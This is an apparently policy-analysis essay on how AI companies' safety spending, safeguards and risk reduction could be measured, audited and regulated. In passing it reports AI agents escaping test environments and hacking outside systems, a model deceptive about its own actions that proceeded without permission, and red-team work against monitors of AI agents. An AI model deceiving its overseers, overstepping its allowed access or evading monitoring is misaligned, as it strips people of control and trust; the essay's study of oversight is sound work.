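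A large AI company could easily find 940,000 sessions in its ordinary traffic, but it would then have to identify the failures. Suppose an AI judge catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions. In the group without the safeguard, it would flag 47 real failures and 470 harmless sessions. People could check those 517 sessions in a few days. Without that check, a safeguard that halved real failures would appear to reduce them by only 5 percent.

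Another solution is to use harder tests, in which failures are more common. If a failure that happens in 1 in 10,000 ordinary sessions happens in 1 in 100 difficult ones, a study needs only 4,700 sessions in each group. To apply the result to ordinary use, researchers have to assume that the safeguard prevents the same proportion of failures in ordinary sessions as in difficult ones. Anthropic's figures give reason to doubt this, because its safeguards stopped very different proportions of attacks in coding and browsing.

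### The price of a prevented failure

A company with an estimate of the effect could do the kind of calculation California requires of its electricity companies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Central value | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra safety spending in a year | $20 million | Known |
| Agent sessions in a year | 400 million | Known |
| Serious failures without the spending | 1 in 10,000 sessions | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
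| Reduction measured in tests | 50 percent | 33 to 75 percent |
| Share of that reduction achieved in real use | 40 percent | 20 to 80 percent |

Without the spending, there would be 40,000 serious failures a year. The spending prevents 8,000 of them (40,000 × 0.5 × 0.4), at a cost of $2,500 each.

If every uncertain input were at the favourable end of its range, the cost would be about $420. If every one were at the unfavourable end, it would be $15,000. The errors are unlikely to line up so neatly. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, they can be combined as ratios:

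combined factor = e^√[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 2.9

Dividing and multiplying $2,500 by this factor gives a range of about $870 to $7,200 for each prevented failure. If a serious failure costs customers $3,000 on average, each dollar of spending saves them between about 42 cents and $3.50. Even with a sensible central estimate, the company would not know whether the programme was worth its cost. Measuring the reduction directly in real use would help more than another laboratory test. If the 40 percent were known exactly, the range would narrow to about $1,100 to $5,600.

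The calculation counts all $20 million as spending caused by the pledge. Suppose the company would have spent the first $10 million anyway, and that this money would have prevented 6,000 of the 8,000 failures because engineers fixed the easiest problems first. The pledge then accounts for only the other 2,000 prevented failures, at $5,000 each. Judging a pledge by the average cost of the whole safety programme can therefore make it look twice as effective as it is.

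### Catastrophes

None of these methods works for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose safety spending halves a company's yearly chance of causing one, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. By the formula above, detecting the difference would take about 47,000 company-years of data from companies that spent the money and another 47,000 from similar companies that didn't. Running that study would be unethical even if there were enough companies.

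Researchers can instead test the steps that would have to go wrong for an attack to succeed. Anthropic's browsing safeguard has two layers, one for incoming material and one for the agent's actions, and an attack has to get past both. If each layer misses 10 percent of attacks and they fail independently, only 1 percent get through. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10 percent get through. Testing each layer alone can't distinguish these cases, so engineers have to attack the combined system. Even then, they can only use attacks that they or their attacking programs come up with.

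Researchers can also run trials of an early step towards some catastrophes. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improved people's skills in a biology laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. The doubling is the forecasters' judgment, since such a trial measures only the improvement in skills.

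Researchers can also use structured expert judgment to estimate the effect of safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The study's median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, the estimate fell back to 0.4 percent.

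This is the comparison that matters, with and without protection at the same level of capability. But the experts judged the two protections together, so their answers don't show how much of the 1.1-point fall came from AI companies' safeguards rather than screening by DNA manufacturers. The question also left out the cost of the safeguards.

The forecasters also have a mixed record. The median respondent expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a follow-up study found that it already had. The Institute also compared forecasts with the results of the Active Site trial and found that superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, had done better than the specialists. Researchers who use such judgments to assess a safety budget should ask about each safeguard separately. They should also include some questions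 that a trial will soon answer, so that they know whose estimates to trust.

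## Who can check the figures and the results?

Anthropic ran both experiments on automated safety research and reported their cost. Most figures on safety spending have the same weakness, because the company under scrutiny produces them. An outsider could separately check whether the company used the money or compute as it said, whether its safeguards work, and whether risk fell. Outsiders have tested many safeguards and written some risk assessments, but none seems to have verified the share of money or compute that a company devotes to safety.

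### What each check needs

| Claim | Records | Access | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company spent what it said | Chip logs, job labels, payroll, invoices, the exact wording of the pledge | Internal accounts, and the staff who label the jobs | Accounting, and enough knowledge of AI research to judge what a job was for |
| The safeguards work | Test results, and a list of the products that run each safeguard | Models with the safeguards on and off, and permission to attack them | Red-teaming, machine learning, and sometimes security or biology |
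| Risk fell | Incidents by date, amounts of use, and samples of real conversations over several years | Internal incident files, unreleased models, and customer data in a protected form | Statistics, incident investigation and forecasting |

A checker can confirm one of these claims and learn very little about the others. In the earlier example of the $10 million misuse filter, an accountant could confirm the spending without learning whether anyone had switched the filter on. A red-teamer could confirm the filter's laboratory score without learning that one product ran without it. Neither would learn how much harm the filter had prevented.

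### Limited and reasonable assurance

Suppose a company says it used 6 percent of its research compute for safety last year, and hires an accountant to check. Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance.

For limited assurance, she would ask staff how they had calculated the figure, repeat the arithmetic and compare the result with earlier periods. If nothing looked wrong, she would report that nothing had come to her attention to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, which gives a high level of confidence but not certainty, she would test the records themselves and then state that the company had calculated the figure fairly in all material respects.

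Someone testing the records could draw 200 of the jobs labelled as safety, giving bigger jobs a proportionally bigger chance of selection, and ask an AI researcher to read the code and the plan for each. If the researcher decides that 30 of them mainly served capability, then about 15 percent of the reported safety compute is mislabelled, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 20 percent, and the safety share falls from 6 to about 5.1 percent. The tester would also have to sample the jobs labelled as capability, since some of those may have been safety work.

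At both levels, the accountant checks a figure against stated criteria, so they could truthfully confirm a number that misleads most readers if the company chose generous definitions.

### Four levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to AI companies. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels and gives what it describes as loose estimates of their costs.

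| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden training runs |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to models, compute allocation records, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment |
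| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, detailed compute accounting, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, and short-notice inspections of buildings and staff | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

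Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, if large investments began soon.

For spending pledges, the important step is from level 1 to level 2, where the auditor first sees how the company allocates its compute. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust, and one early audit shows why. METR (2025), which they count among the first level 1 audits, reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The review relied on Anthropic for its non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key staff.

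Cost is a weak reason to stop at level 1. A $1 million audit would cost about as much as half a day of the compute that Anthropic's safety research seems to use. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may gain from more demand for audits. But even if an audit cost ten times their estimate, the expense would still be small for companies of this size.

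An auditor can also draw a correct conclusion about one system and wrongly apply it to the whole company. An auditor who tested Anthropic's public products in early 2026 could have found the bioweapon filters working and never learned that they were off on the contractor platforms. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. They also want audit findings to expire when a company changes the model or its settings, because a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

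### What chip records can show

Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and measure how much computing a company does, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step for weeks, while serving customers involves many small, separate jobs that rise and fall with demand. A cloud provider can see this difference without reading anyone's data, and its bills give an auditor a record that the AI company didn't write.

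Records of this kind allow a simple check on totals. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its labelled jobs and recorded idle time add up to 70 million, 2 million are missing, or 2.8 percent. That would be a small error in a statement about total compute, but a serious one for a company claiming that 4 percent of its compute went to safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a gap might mean the company doesn't fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor.

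The records can sometimes rule out a claim. If one large training run for a new product took 55 percent of the month's compute and serving customers took 35 percent, safety research can't have taken more than 10 percent.

But they can't easily show what the remaining 10 percent was for, because a chip doesn't record why it was used. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might take the same software, number of chips and power as training it to write better programs. Only the training data would differ, and even the data may not show what dual-purpose work was for.

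The split between training and serving doesn't help much in identifying safety research either. Researchers who test a model for deception or study its internal workings mostly run a finished model, so their computing jobs can look like customer traffic. To identify safety research, a checker has to see the code and research plans and talk to the people involved. Companies guard that information closely because it also shows how they build their models.

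### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could get this kind of access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic acted first. In October it gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

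METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

For its November report on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's own research, METR could take unreleased models into account, which outsiders can't do. But METR says, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot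 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the removed material was not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A short statement like that helps readers decide how much to rely on a report they can see only in part.

METR is probably the outsider best placed to check Anthropic's 6 percent, since Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators would monitor such figures. Infobae reports that Anthropic considers information about its compute commercially sensitive, but METR could confirm a share without revealing a total. If METR reported that safety took between 5 and 7 percent of research compute in a quarter, competitors couldn't work out from that how many chips Anthropic has.

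### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would also become embedded assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the terms fall far short of that.

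Apollo Research's pilot has the clearest terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert the people and systems that control them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may explain publicly how its access was limited.

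The assessors have limited access to OpenAI's staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages.

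The terms for the others vary. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones argues that no company should have the final say over so much of an investigation into itself. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions it lists match Apollo's own account and NPR's reporting.

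OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

These assessors may learn a lot about OpenAI's safeguards, but none of the announced work is about spending. The restrictions on conversation also matter for checking spending, because the public learned about the Superalignment team's missing chips from people who knew the team and talked to reporters. An assessor who could read internal messages in 2023 might have seen managers refusing the team's requests within weeks.

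The most useful checks so far have been much simpler. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Both times they found new vulnerabilities, and they didn't need to know what the monitoring had cost. A company that fixes the vulnerabilities can ask them to try again.

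### Can the checkers be independent?

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The other is harder to avoid, because companies may not invite back an evaluator that publishes something damaging. This pressure doesn't seem to have stopped METR from publishing findings that were awkward for both companies, but outsiders can't tell how it affects the wording of a report.

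Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections for auditors' independence as auditing becomes a business. They argue that a company shouldn't be able to make payment depend on the audit's result, that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the companies they audit, and that people should have to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. In other industries, rules treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply to AI because there are only a handful of frontier companies to audit.

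The small number of evaluators causes problems. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it overlooks a type of failure at one company, it will probably overlook it at the other. Its staff also have too much to read. Mother Jones reports that during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the researchers had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If he means the whole company, he is surely right, but six people could still check one safety share or a few important safeguards.

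Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because details of their safeguards or training can help attackers or competitors. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Other industries protect secret material by letting auditors read it only on company premises, or by giving each auditor access to only part of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that company boards, and sometimes regulators, should receive the full report while the public gets an edited one. They also think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

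### The White House Accord and the laws

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

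This is a sensible structure for checking safeguards, but the Accord sets no level of spending and creates no new legal requirements. It is also a weaker promise than the one Altman had made earlier that month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its November programme as a way to keep its Accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but not the pledge. OpenAI's 20 percent promise of 2023 had loosened in a similar way.

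Binding rules also mostly concern safeguards and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require developers to have an outside audit or disclose how much they spend on safety. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it might not protect someone who complained only that a safety team had received too few chips.

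Illinois SB 315 goes further, with annual audits from 2028. Annual audits would suit yearly spending figures, but auditors will examine spending only if their task includes it. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors instead. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct, and SB 813 proposed that the state designate independent bodies to certify developers.

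The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering inputs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power, but the code doesn't specify how much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice, and that these evaluators often get limited access and little time. The code covers more kinds of danger than California's SB 53. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, it fully includes misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, which SB 53 includes only in part.

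| Arrangement | Spending | Safeguards | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Possible, but no published check yet | Yes | Assessments of risks and incidents, with some removals |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Not in the announced work | Yes, within agreed limits | Some evidence on how models behave in internal use |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, through an outside auditor | No measure |
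| California SB 53 | No | The company describes its own | Reports of serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" resources, with no amount | Yes, with outside evaluators | Reports of serious incidents |

### When a false statement is illegal

A company can also face legal action for what it says about safety, even where no law requires an audit. American securities law lets investors sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers a share sale, generally without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If Anthropic had stated in its prospectus what share of its spending goes to safety, a materially wrong number could have cost it a lot of money. The prospectus gives no figure for safety spending, so investors have no number to challenge.

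A report about the past is easier to challenge than a promise about the future. "Safety used 6 percent of our research compute last year" is either right or wrong under a stated definition. To show that a pledge such as "We will devote 20 percent over four years" was fraudulent, investors would usually need evidence that the company didn't mean it at the time, and a change of plan isn't enough. Regular reporting would therefore make a spending pledge legally stronger as well as easier to check.

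Consumer protection law covers companies' statements to the public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state relies partly on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint describes OpenAI's promises about safety and security as deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the disputed practices.

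OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has cooperated with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

In its case against OpenAI, California says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A state that can demand answers may learn things that invited evaluators don't. But the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

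Lawsuits are a slow way to check a pledge, and they usually follow some harm. They may also lead companies to promise less. If a court decides that OpenAI's statements were deceptive, lawyers at other companies might favor vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously", over percentages that someone could test.

### What the public ratings measure

People with no special access can rate companies using public information. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit publishes about twice a year. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an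 F to 4 for an A.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. But answering also raises a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and because the experts can read about good practices in the answers. Companies that didn't reply may have the same practices. The index therefore measures openness and safety together. Openness is valuable, but an F for a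 company that didn't reply doesn't prove that its products are dangerous.

None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety. The closest ones cover its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Four others are safety benchmarks, on which scores often rise as models become more capable.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. The low grades for the whole industry may partly reflect the panel's high standards. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, at least where the gaps are large, but the difference between 0.88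 and 0.87 means nothing. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

A related study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), covers the eight promises that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023. It relies on what companies have disclosed, so it can't easily distinguish a company with poor security from one that keeps good security secret. It also usefully describes how the promises' wording changed. When the first seven companies signed in July, the promises applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. When eight more signed in September, the promises applied to models more powerful than a company's own current best. Under the July wording, a company behind the frontier could have released a model much stronger than its last one without the promises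 applying.

### Do better grades mean fewer incidents?

If the ratings measured safety well, highly rated companies should have fewer incidents, all else being equal. The incidents reported so far suggest the opposite. Three of the four highest-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, disclosed cases in 2026 in which their models broke into or reached systems outside their tests. The experts had finished collecting evidence before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack couldn't have affected the ratings.

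The companies with good grades have some of the most capable models, and they may simply find and report more incidents, as Rose's large airlines may have done, so it would be a mistake to conclude that good grades make a company dangerous. Nobody publishes the comparable incident rates that a fair test would need.

Even perfect data from nine companies could reliably show only a strong relationship between grades and incidents. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that incidents fall in a perfectly straight line as grades rise. With nine companies, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.67 before researchers could distinguish it from chance with the usual 5 percent test. A weaker correlation of −0.3 could still matter a great deal to the public, but researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

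Several years of ratings would help a little, but rating nine companies four times gives less information than rating 36 companies once, because each company tends to change little from year to year. A better test would follow changes within each company. If Meta's grade rose and its incident rate then fell more than the rates at companies whose grades had stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the index measures something real. This test would require Meta to publish an incident rate that an outsider had checked.

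## Should companies be held to a spending floor or to a required result?

An auditor could check a company against a spending floor, which is a minimum share of spending that must go to safety, or against a required result, such as evidence that a new model can't escape its test environment. Required results are the better rule for dangers that a company can test for before it trains or releases a model. A modest floor makes sense for research on dangers that nobody can test for yet. High floors are harder to defend, because companies under similar rules elsewhere have let their costs rise or relabelled them.

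### The case for a floor

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers made the best-known call for a floor, asking that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. In their 2024 paper in the journal *Science*, they argued that companies were putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. Such a floor is easy to understand, and safety researchers can point to it when managers refuse them chips. But the one-third figure expresses a priority rather than an estimate of what the necessary research would cost.

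AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a more detailed plan, which would also slow the development of stronger models. In its main example, companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Paying customers accounted for about 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to increase that share to more than two and a half times its level.

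The plan's best idea is to counter relabelling by making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety compute, with limited exceptions for secrets such as a model's architecture. The group expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate them, given what it calls "information asymmetry and real ambiguity". A company could still use the safety compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the findings free. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

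A company won't want to run safety experiments on its newest production code if publishing the results means revealing that code, so the research it publishes may cover older or simpler systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it only if the work proved useful. Anthropic's safety research, at roughly 4 percent of all its compute, would fall just short.

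A proposal posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, would require a company to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety once its models reach a set capability score. It draws an analogy with the cost of safety in nuclear power.

The nuclear analogy works better as an argument for required results. American regulators don't tell nuclear operators what share of their budget to spend on safety. They license a plant if it meets their safety requirements, and those requirements determine the cost. One of their benchmarks is a yearly chance of serious damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000. The safety share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose an $8 billion plant includes $2 billion of safety equipment, or 25 percent. If better construction methods cut the other costs from $6 billion to $4 billion, the share rises to 33 percent,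 but the plant is no safer.

### The case for a required result

A company that has to achieve a result can choose the cheapest way to do it. The usual tool for holding it to that result is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as releasing it. It treats "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

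Suppose a company wants to train an agent that is good at hacking. Its safety case might start from the claim that the agent won't reach any outside system during training. To support that claim, the company would have to show that the training environment has no route to the internet, that monitors would detect the agent looking for one, and that staff would stop the run in time. The evidence could include attacks on the environment by the company's strongest models, planted violations and timed drills. A reviewer would then look for gaps, such as a shared service that connects two supposedly separate environments.

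Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and says a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for training frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines it published at the same time cover only reinforcement learning, not the models its staff and customers use.

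Under those guidelines, staff consider in advance how a training run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The post also argues that an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model.

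The strongest evidence for required results is OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A spending floor could not have stopped the release, because the company might have met any floor and still had a deceptive model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to use by staff and then by the public. It accepted that this would slow its releases.

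Supporters of floors often want required results as well. Bengio and colleagues asked for safety cases in the same 2024 paper that called for a spending floor. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk is probably the ideal rule, and proposes compute floors partly because a government could introduce them sooner.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also thinks competition can spread good practice. When a recruit chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Thezvi replies that people who want a job at Anthropic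 have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

Amodei wasn't discussing spending floors, and he wants legislation too. But there is a good argument for giving companies discretion over spending, because much safety work is part of ordinary operations, where a ratio measures it badly. Suppose OpenAI's engineers found a way to catch as many violations with half the monitoring compute. Monitoring would fall from a sixth of the total to an eleventh. If monitoring counted towards the floor, the company would have to make up the difference, so it would have less reason to look for the saving.

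Pauses cause the opposite problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security in OpenAI's research systems caused significant costs and delays. Delay is a sacrifice for safety, but it doesn't appear in a safety budget. It can also raise safety's share of compute by accident. If a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and then pauses 40 units of capability research, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent even though the company runs no extra safety experiments.

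These are good reasons not to judge a company by its safety share alone, but weaker reasons to let it set its own standard in private. OpenAI had complete discretion over how to deliver its 20 percent pledge, and its Superalignment team seems to have received very little.

### India's 2 percent rule

A company that already spends more than the minimum might treat the floor as a target and cut back. India has tested this on a large scale, though with charitable spending. Since April 2014, larger companies have had to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. The rule covers any company with at least 5 billion rupees in net worth, 10 billion in revenue or 50 million in profit. At first, companies that spent less than the minimum only had to explain why.

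The legal scholars Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared companies above and below these thresholds, before and after the law took effect. They found that the law increased social spending. Companies that had spent less than 2 percent raised their spending, but those that had spent more than 2 percent reduced it. One likely reason for the reduction is that generous spending no longer distinguished a company once the law required everyone to spend. Part of the fall might have happened without the law, since companies with unusually high spending in one year tend to spend less in the next.

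Hariom Manchiraju and Shivaram Rajgopal studied share prices around the events that led to the law. They estimated that the law made the companies forced to spend lose about 4 percent of their value, so investors seem to have expected it to cost those companies money. Neither study measured whether schools or health improved.

The total can rise even if the leaders cut back, as it did in India, but it may not. The three equal companies in the earlier example give safety 1, 5 and 12 percent of their research compute. If a regulator set a floor of 6 percent and all three settled there, the total would not change. With diminishing returns, an even split might still be an improvement, unless the company that halved its safety research has the most dangerous models.

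India later tightened the rule. Companies now have to pay unspent money into a public fund or set it aside for projects already under way. They can also count spending above 2 percent towards the next three years' obligations, which reduces the disadvantage of spending more than required in one year.

### What a ratio did to insurers' costs

American health insurers face a much higher ratio. Since 2011 they have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. The rule leaves taxes and certain fees out of the calculation:

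ratio = (claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference to its customers, and no one has to win a lawsuit first. Insurers refunded about $1.1 billion for the first year.

The spending floor also weakened insurers' incentive to control costs. Suppose an insurer must spend 80 percent of premiums on claims or refund the shortfall. If it collects $100 million in premiums, after taxes and fees, and pays $75 million in claims, it refunds $5 million and keeps $20 million for administration and profit. If claims rise to $80 million, it refunds nothing and still keeps $20 million, so it gains nothing by holding claims at $75 million. If claims later rise to $88 million and premiums to $110 million, it can keep $22 million.

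Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone tested whether this happened by comparing insurers according to how far below the threshold they had been before the rule. The further below it an insurer had been, the more its claims costs rose, almost one for one. Costs rose by about 7 percent for individual plans and 2 percent for group plans, while premiums didn't change. The extra money may have paid for more care for some patients, but it may also have paid for the same care at higher prices for others.

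Insurers also stretched the definitions. Federal regulators found that some had counted part of their spending on offices, human resources and marketing as quality improvement. Others had agreed to pay doctors and hospitals bonuses if the insurer's ratio was too low, so money that they would otherwise have refunded to customers counted as claims. In 2022, more than a decade after the rule began, the regulators tightened the definitions of quality improvement and of the bonuses that count as claims.

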